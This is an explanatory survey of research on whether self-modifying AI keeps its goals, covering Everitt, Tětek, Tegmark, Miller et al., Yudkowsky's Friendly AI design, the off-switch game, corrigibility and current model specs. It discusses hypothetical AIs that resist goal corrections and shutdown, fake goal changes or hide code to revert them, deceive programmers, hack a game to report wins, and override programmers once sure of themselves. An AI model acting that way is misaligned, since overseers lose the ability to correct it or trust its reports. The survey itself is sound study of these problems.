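Suppose, for illustration, that the AI averages 0.6 a move while it is trying to win. If it stopped caring about chess, it would average only 0.1 by its old utility function but 1 by its new one. With γ at 0.9, the total counted from the move after the change is 10 times the average, which gives 6 if the AI keeps trying to win. If it stops caring, the total is 1 by the old utility function and 10 by the new one.

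| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of using the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent violates the second premise. After the change it no longer needs to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. The ignorant agent violates the first premise and may damage itself by accident. A Mars rover that hits a rock and damages its own computer has, in a sense, modified itself, and an ignorant agent would not foresee how the damage would change its behavior.

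Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. In their proof for this kind of agent, which they call realistic, they assume that the present version always takes the best action by the original goals. Choosing the next version is one of its actions, and a version that would act worse by those goals gets a strictly lower score, so the present version will not choose it. The next version therefore also acts as well as possible by the original goals, and the same reasoning applies to every later version. The agent may still change itself in other ways, for example by making its code faster. The proof covers every ideal realistic agent, whereas Bill Hibbard had earlier proved only that *some* ideal agent would not modify itself.

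Everitt and colleagues admitted that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goals, since the definition nearly guarantees it. The result is more useful as advice to designers than as a prediction about the AI that people will build. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly which actions would modify it and how, and it covers only changes to the agent itself. The realistic chess player will leave its utility function alone, but the theorem doesn't rule out that it will hack the chessboard program to report a win after every move.

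*Closest stable alternative preferences*, a short note on AI control, describes the stability of such agents as "almost a theorem" and lists several conditions. Two of them are that the agent's own limitations must not affect its motives and that no other agent may care how it works inside. Each of these conditions can fail, with quite different results.

### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt's realistic agent never makes a mistake in choosing its actions. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if it is merely very good at choosing. They defined an *ε-optimizer* as an agent whose choices cost it at most ε in expected, discounted utility compared with the best possible choices. If such an agent can't modify itself, its loss stays within ε at every later time as well. If it can, the worst-case loss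 in the utility still to come, measured at step *t*, is

ε / γ^(*t* − 1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ).

Since γ is less than 1, this grows exponentially. If γ is again 0.9, the agent can get at most 10. With ε at 0.01, a thousandth of that, the possible loss is 0.01 at the start, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it has reached 10, so the agent may by then be achieving nothing by its original goals.

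The cause is the discounting. At the first step, the agent values a utility of 10 at step 67 at less than 0.01, because it multiplies it by 0.9 sixty-six times. An agent that may make errors worth 0.01 today can therefore adopt a successor that will become useless at step 67 and still be within its limit. The agent counts this as almost no loss, even though the people who wanted it to work for a long time have lost almost everything. They may have put in the discounting only because planning for the distant future takes too much computing.

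Limited knowledge has a different effect. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that optimize perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function or slightly wrong beliefs about the world. The table gives these agents' worst-case losses for the same γ, with an error of 0.01 in each case.

| Type of error | Step 1 | Step 23 | Step 45 | Step 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | 0.01 | 0.10 | 1.03 | 10 |
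| Wrong utility function | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Wrong beliefs | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |

An agent with slightly wrong beliefs can do much worse at first, but its losses don't grow, because it keeps acting perfectly on those beliefs and never adopts a successor that it expects to do worse by its own standards. An agent that discounts the future too heavily also has a fixed limit on its losses, provided that it optimizes perfectly. It is rather surprising that the losses from wrong beliefs don't grow, since one would expect such beliefs to be the greater danger to a mind that edits itself.

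These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues did not predict that every such agent would do this badly. They assumed that the agent can make any change to itself at any time and that no human ever corrects it. The speed of the loss also depends on how patient the agent is. With γ = 0.99 and an initial error of the same proportion, the loss becomes total after almost 700 steps. Still, the argument requires a guarantee that holds over many thousands of modifications, and no real system optimizes perfectly. The theorem therefore gives no long-term assurance that a real system's goals will survive, though they might drift quite slowly or hardly at all.

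### When the goal stops making sense

The physicist Max Tegmark doubted the second premise, though for a different reason. An agent can judge a change by its present goals only if those goals still mean something. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that a self-improving AI would want both to keep its goals and to improve its model of the world, and that these are in tension because the better model might show that a goal is "misguided, meaningless or even undefined".

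His example is an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, but then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. If every possible future contains zero saved souls, all futures are equally good by the AI's goal, and it has no reason to prefer keeping that goal to changing it. Yudkowsky had considered a similar problem in 2001, in an AI that has finished its only task and finds every action equally worthless. He thought it might become inactive, go on pursuing some leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit".

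A goal such as "maximize the meaningfulness of human life" might fail in the same way, and less obviously. Tegmark thought the only goals sure to stay well defined were those based on physical quantities, such as energy, entropy or the amount of computation in the universe. People are not the best way to maximize any of these, so a superintelligence with such a goal could probably achieve it better without us.

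The problem may not be as bad as he feared. People went from thinking matter was solid to thinking it was mostly empty space, and they still wanted chairs. Most goals seem to survive most discoveries in some form. But someone or something has to decide how to restate the old goal in terms of the new picture, and the goal-preservation argument doesn't help with that decision. Two AIs that began with the same goal could translate it differently, and each could believe it had kept its goal.

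Tegmark had two further reasons for doubt. One is that people's goals change as they grow up and learn, and he saw no evidence that this stops above some level of intelligence. That is true, but children do not predict how each change will affect their goals and then approve it. When people do get such a choice, they behave more like Gandhi. Tegmark himself asked whether anybody would accept an IQ-raising brain implant if they knew it would make them want to kill their loved ones.

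The other reason is an analogy with contraception. Evolution shaped human beings to pass on their genes, but once people understood this, they felt no duty to go along with it. Tegmark suggested that an AI might come to see the goal we give it as equally banal and look for ways around it. Yet most people never had the goal of having as many descendants as possible. Evolution gave them a mixture of desires, such as those for sex and sweet food, and Tegmark agreed that people are loyal to those. If the comparison holds, an AI will also be loyal to the desires its training produced, which may differ from the ones its designers intended. That is a serious worry about getting a goal into an AI, but not a reason to think an AI would abandon goals it really has.

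### When it pays to change

The Gandhi example assumes that nobody threatens him. Suppose a villain with a brain scanner threatened to kill everyone in a city unless Gandhi took the pill that would make him a murderer. If Gandhi cared only about how many people are murdered, he might have to take it, because he would kill fewer people than the villain would.

In 2008 Omohundro listed three exceptions to goal preservation. Two are rather exotic. A system might have a utility function that rewards it for having a different one, or it might delete part of a very large utility function to save memory. He thought the third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, was more interesting. An agent might add a desire for revenge to its goals and show this to its enemies to deter attacks.

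Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, worked out many more cases of this kind. An agent should change its utility function if it expects the change to produce better results *by its old utility function*. Miller and colleagues thought that this would usually happen only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly see its utility function.

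In one example, two agents have to split $100, and if they can't agree, both get nothing. An agent that simply wants money might expect $50. It could threaten to refuse anything below $80, but the threat isn't believable, since it would still prefer $20 to nothing. If it visibly changes its goals so that it would rather get nothing than accept less than $80, the other agent will probably give in and take $20. By its old goals, the first agent has gained $30, which it couldn't have done by acting stubborn while keeping those goals. But if both agents make the same change, they both get nothing.

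Everitt's theorem does not cover such cases because it assumes that an agent's changes to itself do not affect what it observes after a given action. That assumption is reasonable for a chess program with a text interface, but it is false wherever others can inspect an agent's goals and react to them.

In these cases all three premises hold and the agent still gives up its old goals. The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than its name suggests. An agent will change its goals only when it expects the change to serve the goals it has now. Even this may do little to protect its original goals over several changes. Miller and colleagues imagined a paperclip maximizer that forms an alliance with a thumbtack maximizer. To win each other's trust, both change their goals to care equally about paperclips and thumbtacks, and each expects this to produce more of its favorite product. They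 then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their new goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The first AI now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, although it approved each step and made no mistake in its reasoning.

When it first changed its goals, the AI could have protected itself by adding a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standards of its original goals. But its ally would then have had less reason to trust it. Miller and colleagues also noted that an AI would do even better if it could convince others that it had changed its goals when it had not, or if it hid a program that would later change them back. They expected AIs to try such tricks and other AIs to look for them.

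This exception offers people limited reassurance. A weak AI that fears being switched off may have a reason to adopt goals its programmers like, if they can read its goals well enough to catch it pretending. An AI that has quickly become the most powerful agent in its surroundings has no such reason, and Miller and colleagues thought it would probably keep its goals. Yudkowsky wanted designers to prepare for this situation.

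### Bad goals get the same protection

The argument would hold even if Gandhi were a bad man. Everitt and colleagues warned that an agent's keeping its goals is little comfort if those goals were bad to begin with. They named resistance to modification as the main risk of the realistic agent, the only one of the three that reliably keeps its goals.

The traffic controller described earlier was scored only on accidents, and it turned every light in the city red. When its designers see their mistake and try to add a goal of letting people travel, the controller predicts that its edited self would let cars move and that some would crash. That outcome is worse by its present goal, so it refuses the edit for the same reason that Gandhi refuses the pill.

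Letting the AI learn its goals gradually may not be enough either. If learning works by changing the utility function a little at a time, a realistic agent will not want the future changes. Everitt and colleagues noted that it would then want to modify itself to stop learning, which would leave it with the incomplete goals it had learned so far.

*What I Think, If Not Why*, a list of predictions about self-improving AI, describes how an AI's values might drift and then become fixed. In what it calls the default case, researchers without deep insight build an AI that begins to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes make it more capable but may also shift its values. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to guarantee that further improvements won't change its values, which are frozen from then on. This is speculation, but it fits the theoretical results fairly well, since errors of choice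 can make goals drift and the proof of stability applies only to an agent that has stopped making such errors. The frozen values might be ones that neither the designers nor the first version of the AI had chosen.

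## How Friendly AI was meant to correct its own goals

An agent that protects its present goals also protects any mistakes its programmers made in them. Yudkowsky illustrated the problem in 2001 with comic dialogues. A programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. The programmer protests, but the AI sees no reason to change its goal, since that would lead to fewer copies. Another AI's higher goal is to make the programmer satisfied with its goals, so it plans to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction. A more sensible AI takes the protest as evidence that it misunderstood and agrees to change, but it has already transformed the Midwest. Only the last AI, the kind Yudkowsky wanted to build, asks whether the programmer meant copies before it acts.

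### Why a safeguard needs the AI's consent

Yudkowsky wrote that "you cannot coerce a self-modifying AI". An AI that can rewrite all of its code will keep only what it sees a reason to keep. Suppose programmers insert code that makes the AI believe the sky is green and ignore all contrary evidence. A young AI will go on believing this, but a more mature one will eventually examine its beliefs, notice that nothing supports this one, and remove the code.

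Some changes do last, because the AI would eventually have made them itself. If a programmer gives the AI a faster way to sort lists, the AI will keep it. Even if somebody restores the slow method and erases every memory of the fast one, the AI will sooner or later find a fast method again. Yudkowsky wanted safeguards to last for the same reason. Programmers could add something that the AI could not yet understand, provided that the AI would later agree with it and that it didn't depend on a falsehood.

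Yudkowsky called this kind of agreement between an AI and its programmers *unity of will*. He thought it was possible even for a safeguard such as an off switch, where we expect the AI to take its own side, because evolution gave people that habit and an AI need not have it. If a Friendly AI were asked about a different AI, new and untested, that was about to take over a city's traffic, it would presumably answer that people should watch the new AI closely and be able to stop it. If it has no bias in its own favor, it should give the same answer about itself.

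A safeguard can therefore be worth having even if it slightly hinders a good AI. Suppose an off switch makes a good traffic controller 1 unit less useful but prevents a loss of 1,000 units if the controller is faulty. The switch is worth having if the chance of a fault is more than about one in a thousand, and any honest estimate for a new AI would be higher.

Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to honesty. Programmers can repair an AI only if they can see what it is thinking, so an AI that wants them to repair it has a reason to hide nothing. But a future version of the AI might decide it should hide something. It could be right, for instance if the programmers were about to damage it by mistake, but if all we know about a future AI is that it thinks it should deceive its programmers, it has more likely gone wrong than found a good reason. The present AI should therefore help build safeguards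 that its future self can't defeat, even though they would also block the rare justified deception.

One such safeguard was a permanent, human-readable log of the AI's thoughts. It would record an intention to hide something before the AI could carry it out. Yudkowsky called this a "poor man's flight recorder". A fuller version would record every input with exact timing, so that people could reconstruct any moment of the AI's past and search it years later with better tools. The simpler log helps only if the intention appears in the recorded thoughts and people recognize it.

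### Goals as hypotheses

An AI and its programmers can settle disagreements about subgoals by checking facts. Disagreements about final goals are harder to settle, because an AI that takes its own final goals to be correct by definition has nothing to check them against. Yudkowsky proposed an alternative called *external reference semantics*, in which the AI distinguishes between Friendliness, which is something outside it, and its current description of Friendliness, which may be wrong. The AI aims at Friendliness itself and treats what the programmers say as evidence about what Friendliness is.

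Whether an AI cheats or accepts correction depends on what exactly it is trying to achieve. Suppose an AI that controls traffic has a file called "good traffic" that contains the words "few accidents and short journeys". If it aims at whatever the file contains, it can succeed by replacing the words with something easier. If it aims at few accidents and short journeys, it won't cheat like that, but it will also resist when its programmers want to add quiet streets at night. Yudkowsky wanted it to aim at good traffic, and to treat the words in the file as only the best description so far. It would then have no reason to replace them with something easier, and it would have a good reason to listen to programmers who want to improve the description.

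He illustrated how the listening would work using 100,000 possible worlds. The AI is considering an action, X, and is 90% sure that X is Friendly, so X is Friendly in 90,000 of the worlds. The AI expects that if X is Friendly, the programmer will probably say so, will almost never say the opposite, and sometimes won't comment. If X is unFriendly, it expects that the programmer will very likely object.

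| | Programmer says X is Friendly | Programmer says X is unFriendly | Programmer says nothing | All worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is Friendly | 72,000 | 9 | 17,991 | 90,000 |
| X is unFriendly | 100 | 9,000 | 900 | 10,000 |
| Chance that X is Friendly | 99.86% | 0.10% | 95.24% | 90% |

If the programmer says that X is Friendly, the AI can rule out every world except the 72,100 in the first column. X is Friendly in 72,000 of them, or 99.86%. If the programmer objects, the chance that X is Friendly falls to 0.10%. A single remark therefore makes the AI almost certain either way, even though it was fairly confident beforehand.

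Silence raises the chance that X is a good idea from 90% to 95.24%, because programmers comment on bad ideas more reliably than on good ones. Yudkowsky called this an unintended consequence. It could be dangerous if the AI forgot to ask whether the programmer had noticed X, because a programmer who has gone home for the night would be silent whether X was good or bad.

The AI also has a reason to seek corrections. Suppose a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90% chance of being right. The plan then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% chance of being Friendly. The doubt about the description usually doesn't affect which plan the AI chooses, since it applies to every plan equally. But it does count against a plan that would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would lose its chance to learn what the description leaves out. The AI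 therefore seeks their corrections even though "satisfy the programmers" isn't one of its goals. Giving an AI that goal was the mistake that led to the plan for brain surgery.

Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals would not be enough to produce this behavior. Suppose programmers give "few accidents" a probability of 0.7 and "quiet streets" 0.3, and write code that changes these numbers whenever somebody presses certain keys. The numbers may only be weights that set how hard the AI pursues each goal. "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one", he wrote. Worse, the AI may be pursuing the keypresses themselves, in which case it could get what it wants by taking over the keyboard. An AI that treated the keypresses as evidence about good traffic would have no reason to do this, because it would learn nothing from pressing the keys itself.

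The argument is also circular, since the AI believes what the programmers say partly because they have said they are reliable. Yudkowsky thought this was acceptable if they really are reliable, but it limits how far the AI can trust them. If the AI reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2% chance its programmers are deluded about everything, nothing they say can make it more than 99.8% sure. Exaggerating their confidence doesn't help either, because if they claim to be 99% sure of 100 statements and only 95 prove true, the AI will learn that their "99%" means 95%.

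A deliberate lie would do more damage, especially if the programmers told other lies to support it. The AI would have to doubt everything it had learned from them, including the methods it uses to detect lies. Yudkowsky called this sort of event a *philosophical crisis*, and the rest of his design is largely an attempt to make an AI that could survive one.

### Learning the reasons behind the rules

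So far the AI knows only that its programmers are a good source of information about Friendliness, not where they got that information. Yudkowsky used an example to show how an AI could begin, in a very small way, to work out goals that nobody gave it. He imagined a traffic AI whose programmers tell it, one vehicle at a time, that thousands of different vehicles should travel at 40 miles per hour. An accident stops them before they get to vehicle 4,145. The AI will probably send that vehicle off at 40 as well, because one general rule explains the instructions better than thousands of coincidences.

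*Shaper/anchor semantics* extends this from guessing the rules to understanding the reasons for them. A *shaper* is anything that helps produce a person's moral conclusions. It may be a principle such as equality, a habit of asking for reasons, or a false belief. Suppose somebody proposes that a Friendly AI should give half as much weight to requests from people whose surnames begin with P. Most of us would reject this immediately, because there seems to be no reason for it. If we heard that such people are responsible for 90% of mime performances, we might ask whether that is true and whether it matters. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could reject the proposal in the same way, even if no programmer had foreseen it.

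An AI that knows the reasons for its goals can also correct the programmers who gave them. For example, programmers might tell a traffic controller to close Mill Street in the afternoon because they care about children and wrongly believe that most accidents involving children happen there. The AI can keep the concern for children, check the accident records, and overrule the programmers by their own standards by closing a different street.

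People can't always explain their moral opinions. An *anchor* is a conclusion whose reasons the AI doesn't fully know. If a programmer feels strongly that the AI should never block the road to the hospital, but gives a bad argument for it, the AI shouldn't drop the rule as soon as it refutes the argument. It should suppose there may be a better reason and look for it. Yudkowsky told programmers not to mark every rule as an anchor just out of nervousness, because the AI would correctly conclude that the marks were evidence of nervousness.

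### How the AI would judge its own design

An AI could understand every reason for its goals and still have a fault in the machinery that uses them. Yudkowsky therefore extended the method to the AI's code and overall design, and called this *causal validity semantics*. The AI regards itself as the result of a chain of causes that runs from its programmers' intentions through their decisions and keystrokes to its code, and any step may have gone wrong. If an AI means to type "friendly" and finds that it has typed "frqendly", it deletes the "q" because it didn't intend to type it. It should treat a badly designed goal system as a larger mistake of the same kind.

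Under this scheme, a line of code is only evidence that somebody once thought the AI should contain it. Yudkowsky gave the example of a sudden craving for ice cream. If programmers wrote the craving into the code, it would last only if they could have created it just as well by telling the AI that it ought to want ice cream.

The AI could even agree to give up the theory its programmers had used to build it. If they got a "horrible sinking sensation" about the whole design, the AI should take that as a sign that something was deeply wrong and help them replace the design. Yudkowsky later summed up the idea in *Re: QUES: CFAI*, a message to the SL4 mailing list: "Be the AI that the best possible programmer would have built." In another message in that discussion, he wrote that he had wanted a strategy that would always work, rather than a theory that depended on a few key assumptions.

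It is hard to avoid assuming, however, that the AI needs a way to tell good causes from bad ones. Yudkowsky started from a rule that most people find natural: "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Under this rule, the AI should disregard a goal that appeared because radiation flipped a bit in its memory. But the programmers' goals also have causes, which go back through their upbringing and evolution to the Big Bang, where nobody can find a good intention. An AI that applied the rule without limit would therefore have to reject every goal, including any wish to follow the rule. Yudkowsky spent a year or two relying on the possibility of an objective morality that would solve this problem, but later decided that his design should not depend on one.

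His solution was *renormalization*, in which the AI uses its whole system of values to judge each part of the system and the history that produced it. For example, suppose the traffic controller's programmers taught it that pedestrians do not count after dark. The controller compares this rule with its concern for human life and its preference against arbitrary exceptions. It also finds that the rule came from a programmer's oversight, so it removes the rule and uses the improved system to examine the rest. The process is circular, but no single principle is kept just because it implies its own correctness.

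This is roughly how people revise their own philosophies. Suppose a woman grew up believing that people from the next town are dishonest. She notices that the belief conflicts with her sense of fairness and came from an uncle who made up stories. She drops the belief and trusts the uncle's other opinions less. Her sense of fairness also came from her family, but she can't put all her values aside and start again, because she would have nothing left to judge with. Yudkowsky thought an AI would do this better than most people, because it could trace where its beliefs came from and would not share the human tendency to invent excuses for what we already want.

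The comparison is also a reason for doubt, because thoughtful people can revise their philosophies for decades and still disagree completely. Renormalization removes the parts of a system that conflict with the rest, so it can do little about a bad value that fits well with all the others. The AI must start with values good enough to lead it to the right ones, and Yudkowsky couldn't prove which values would do that. In 2001, he called his conclusion "still very tentative".

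Yudkowsky suggested a test, which he called a *wisdom tournament*. The AI would solve a moral problem again while pretending to have false information, faulty hardware or even an instinct to kill, to find out whether its good behavior would survive. The obvious way to run the test is with a corrupted copy of the AI, but he considered that far too dangerous and wasn't sure how to avoid the problem.

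Hibbard's *SIAI critique* (2003) objected to the emphasis on reasoning. Hibbard agreed that Bayesian reasoning, as in the example of the 100,000 worlds, is important, but argued that it has to grow out of experience and reinforcement learning. He illustrated this with the recommendation about causal validity. The 2001 book says much more about how a wise AI would reason than about how it would become wise, but it does discuss teaching. A programmer who types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it has shown the AI that words can differ from intentions. Later lessons could involve mistakes in the programmer's thinking.

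### Slowing down for the programmers

All of this takes intelligence, so Yudkowsky expected a young AI's guesses about shapers to be useless, or right only by coincidence. Meanwhile the AI might become very good at rewriting its code, since that skill doesn't require understanding Friendliness. He therefore proposed *controlled ascent*, a temporary halt in self-improvement that lets the programmers catch up.

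Yudkowsky thought that any program that improves itself should have at least a crude version of this. His cautionary example was Eurisko, an early AI program by Douglas Lenat that could improve its own rules. As far as he knew, nobody had considered even a remote chance that it would take off, and it had no safeguard in case it did. Manhattan Project physicists had at least calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

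The basic device is a counter that goes up by one whenever the program improves itself. Programmers can press a button to confirm that they have looked at the recent changes and seen nothing wrong, and those changes no longer count towards the limit. Yudkowsky assumed 1,000 improvements on a normal day and suggested these thresholds:

| Improvements not yet approved | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The program may send the programmers an early alert |
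| 50,000 | It stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | It saves its current state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down if it is still running |

The gap between 50,000 and 51,000 allows for some automatic learning that continues after the AI has stopped trying to improve itself. The program checks the counter after every improvement rather than, say, every hour, because a fast machine might change enormously in an hour. At the normal rate, only 14,000 unapproved improvements would accumulate during a two-week vacation, so the programmers could leave the program running.

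Ordinary code is enough to stop a simple program, but a more capable AI might mistake that code for a bug and remove it, so Yudkowsky gave the AI a reason to slow down. The AI improves itself because it expects to become better at being Friendly, but too many changes without outside guidance could make it unFriendly. In his illustration, further improvement is worth +1,000 to the AI at first, −100 after 50,000 changes, and −10,000 after 51,000. The AI then keeps the improvements it has already made but has reason to wait for the programmers before making more.

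Yudkowsky admitted that the counter treats all improvements alike, so it could miss a few very large ones, or an AI that reached general intelligence before number 50,000. It would also be hard to say what counts as one improvement to a modern language model, whose training adjusts billions of numbers at a time. And unless the programmers who come in the next morning understand tens of thousands of changes before they press the button, their approval means very little. Yudkowsky thought a short delay was worth having, but wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" while it lasted.

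### When the AI thinks it knows better

The AI in this design listens to its programmers because they know more than it does about Friendliness. That reason weakens as the AI learns. Yudkowsky expected it to reach a point, the *Bayesian Boundary*, at which it could predict anything its programmers might say, so hearing them say it would add no information. After that, he thought the AI should still do whatever they would have told it to do for valid reasons, but it need not wait for them to speak.

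This works well if the AI is right about what counts as a valid reason. If it is wrong, the programmers may be unable to convince it, because it has already predicted their objections and decided that they come from fear or prejudice. Yudkowsky recommended that a young AI follow human decisions even when they look disastrous, after complaining as much as possible. But the AI also has to decide for itself when it no longer counts as young.

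Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017) studied a simple version of the problem in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or let a person decide. They found that if the robot is unsure what the person wants, it has a reason to let the person decide, provided that the person chooses well enough. Suppose a traffic controller's plan is worth 10 if it is good and −10 if it is bad, while switching off is worth 0. The table gives the controller's expected value for each choice.

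| Controller's confidence in the plan | Act without asking | Ask a person who is always right | Ask a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

At 60% confidence, the controller gains a lot by asking, even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. At 99%, it gains almost nothing by asking a perfect judge and expects to lose by asking an ordinary one. This is true whether or not the 99% is justified, so a controller that has wrongly become sure of itself will act without asking, which is when people most need to be able to stop it.

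Uncertainty doesn't help much if the AI is uncertain about the wrong things. Suppose the programmers let it consider many possible balances between accidents and delays but forget about noise. It may study people's choices for years and become very confident about the balance, but it will never suspect that some of their objections are about noise. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2018) constructed small examples in which similar programmer errors remove an AI's reason to obey a shutdown command. An AI that is still uncertain can also stop asking people questions if it thinks they have nothing more to teach it, and choose the plan that does best on average across the remaining possibilities.

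By then, Yudkowsky had helped define a different aim. *Corrigibility* (2015), which he wrote with Soares, Fallenstein and Armstrong, calls an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates with what its makers regard as a correction, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. A corrigible AI lets people shut it down and doesn't deceive or manipulate them. It also keeps its safety measures working, or at least reports that they are broken, and makes sure its successors are corrigible too. A corrigible AI should accept a correction even when it thinks the correction is wrong, whereas the AI in the 2001 design accepts one because it thinks the correction is probably right.

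Soares and colleagues found this surprisingly hard to achieve, even for an AI with a single shutdown button. The obvious method is to give the AI its normal utility function until somebody presses the button, and then one that rewards shutting down. Suppose an AI that controls traffic expects a utility of 100 from doing its job and 10 from shutting down. It will try to keep people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 200 instead, the AI will try to get somebody to press the button.

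They therefore considered adding a bonus that exactly cancels the difference. In the first case the bonus would be 90, so that the controller expects 100 either way and has no reason to influence the person at the button. But then the controller also has no reason to repair a broken button or to give its successor a button. None of the proposals they examined met all of their requirements, and they left the problem open.

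### Written principles for today's models

AI companies now publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave, and train the models to follow them. Much of the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude explains the reasons behind its guidance. Anthropic hopes that Claude will agree with its values and apply them in new situations, so it relies mainly on Claude's judgment, with a few absolute prohibitions. This approach is similar to what Yudkowsky wanted from shapers.

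The constitution is more cautious about cases where Claude disagrees. For now, it ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's wider ethical judgment, because training may have given Claude mistaken values that nobody has noticed. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape. Anthropic hopes Claude will accept this argument but wants the priority to hold even if it doesn't, which makes the approach much closer to corrigibility than to unity of will.

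OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized around five values in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and that its models should not pursue it autonomously, as a Friendly AI in the 2001 sense would.

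The new Spec also differs from Yudkowsky's proposal on acting on predictions. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model may point this out, but it must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. The same applies to instructions from OpenAI, including the Spec itself. An AI past the Bayesian Boundary would do roughly the opposite, acting on corrections its programmers had not yet made. OpenAI's rule gives up some of the benefit of a very perceptive AI, but it leaves people a chance to say the prediction was wrong.

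Mowshowitz welcomed a new section of OpenAI's Spec that tells the model to support correction and shutdown and to report signs that it is misaligned. He regretted that OpenAI had removed "love humanity" along with much of its guidance on style, and he saw the Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. He also complained that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once. Yudkowsky's 2001 advice to teach a concept through cases in which its presence makes a difference would help here. If honesty, kindness and the law all forbid something, a model can learn to avoid it without learning which of them matters.

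*OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec and is looking for training methods that would help them internalize it. The 2001 design relied on an AI having explicit goals that programmers could read and label as hypotheses, but a language model has no such list inside it. Its makers can write that its values are open to correction, but training may produce a model that can explain this perfectly and still behave differently.

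On the other hand, the companies can retrain today's models whether or not the models agree, because the models don't normally control their own parameters. Yudkowsky thought nobody would have this power over a mature seed AI. Safeguards therefore don't yet need the AI's consent to last, but they may if AI takes over the training of its successors, because the models would then strongly influence which safeguards are passed on.

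## Whether a mind can prove that its next version is safe

An AI that wants to pass on good goals and safeguards can still make a mistake while rewriting itself and produce a successor that looks right but wants something slightly different. Even one such mistake could last, because the successor would protect its altered goals. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI spent several years studying whether an AI could avoid such mistakes by proving mathematically that its next version is safe. One obstacle they found is that an AI that relies on proof can't easily trust a successor that relies on the same kind of proof, even if the two are identical.

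### How small risks add up

Suppose each rewrite has a 0.1% chance of corrupting an AI's goals, and no later version repairs the damage. The chance that the goals survive *n* rewrites is then 0.999^*n*. The table gives the result for this and two smaller risks.

| Risk per rewrite | Goals survive 1,000 rewrites | Goals survive 10,000 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 36.8% | 0.0045% |
| 0.01% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
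| 0.0001% | 99.9% | 99.0% |

An AI that is 99.9% sure each rewrite will preserve its goals is almost certain to lose them over 10,000 rewrites. To have a 99% chance of keeping them, it must limit the risk to about one in a million per rewrite.

This calculation assumes that every rewrite carries the same risk and that the risks are independent, and both assumptions could be wrong. If the risk started at 0.1% and halved with each version, the total would never exceed 0.2%. If all the danger came from a single misunderstanding, 10,000 rewrites might be hardly more dangerous than one. So ordinary confidence isn't enough for a long series of changes, but it doesn't follow that every change needs a proof.

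Testing alone builds confidence slowly. To be 95% sure that a failure rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about three million trials without a failure, and the trials have to resemble real use. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, gave an example of how reality can differ from a test. In 2002, two researchers set a program to evolve an electronic circuit that would oscillate. It instead turned the tracks on the circuit board into a crude radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant.

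Soares and Fallenstein wanted designers to understand why a system would behave well, in addition to checking that it had passed its tests. People already use formal logic to check critical software such as autopilots. An AI might do the same for its most dangerous changes to itself, even if it reasoned less strictly about everything else.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. Its two parts run side by side. One does the ordinary work, such as controlling traffic lights, by any method its programmers choose. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's entire initial code, what the programmers know about the environment, and the utility function. It looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now would bring more utility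 than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, it switches to the new program, which may replace any part of the machine, including the proof searcher.

"Leaving the code alone" includes continuing the search, so the machine takes account of better rewrites it might find later and won't accept a small gain that would block a larger one. Schmidhuber also made goal preservation a condition of every rewrite. The machine must prove that a new utility function would be useful by its present one, so it can't switch to one that promises enormous rewards for nothing.

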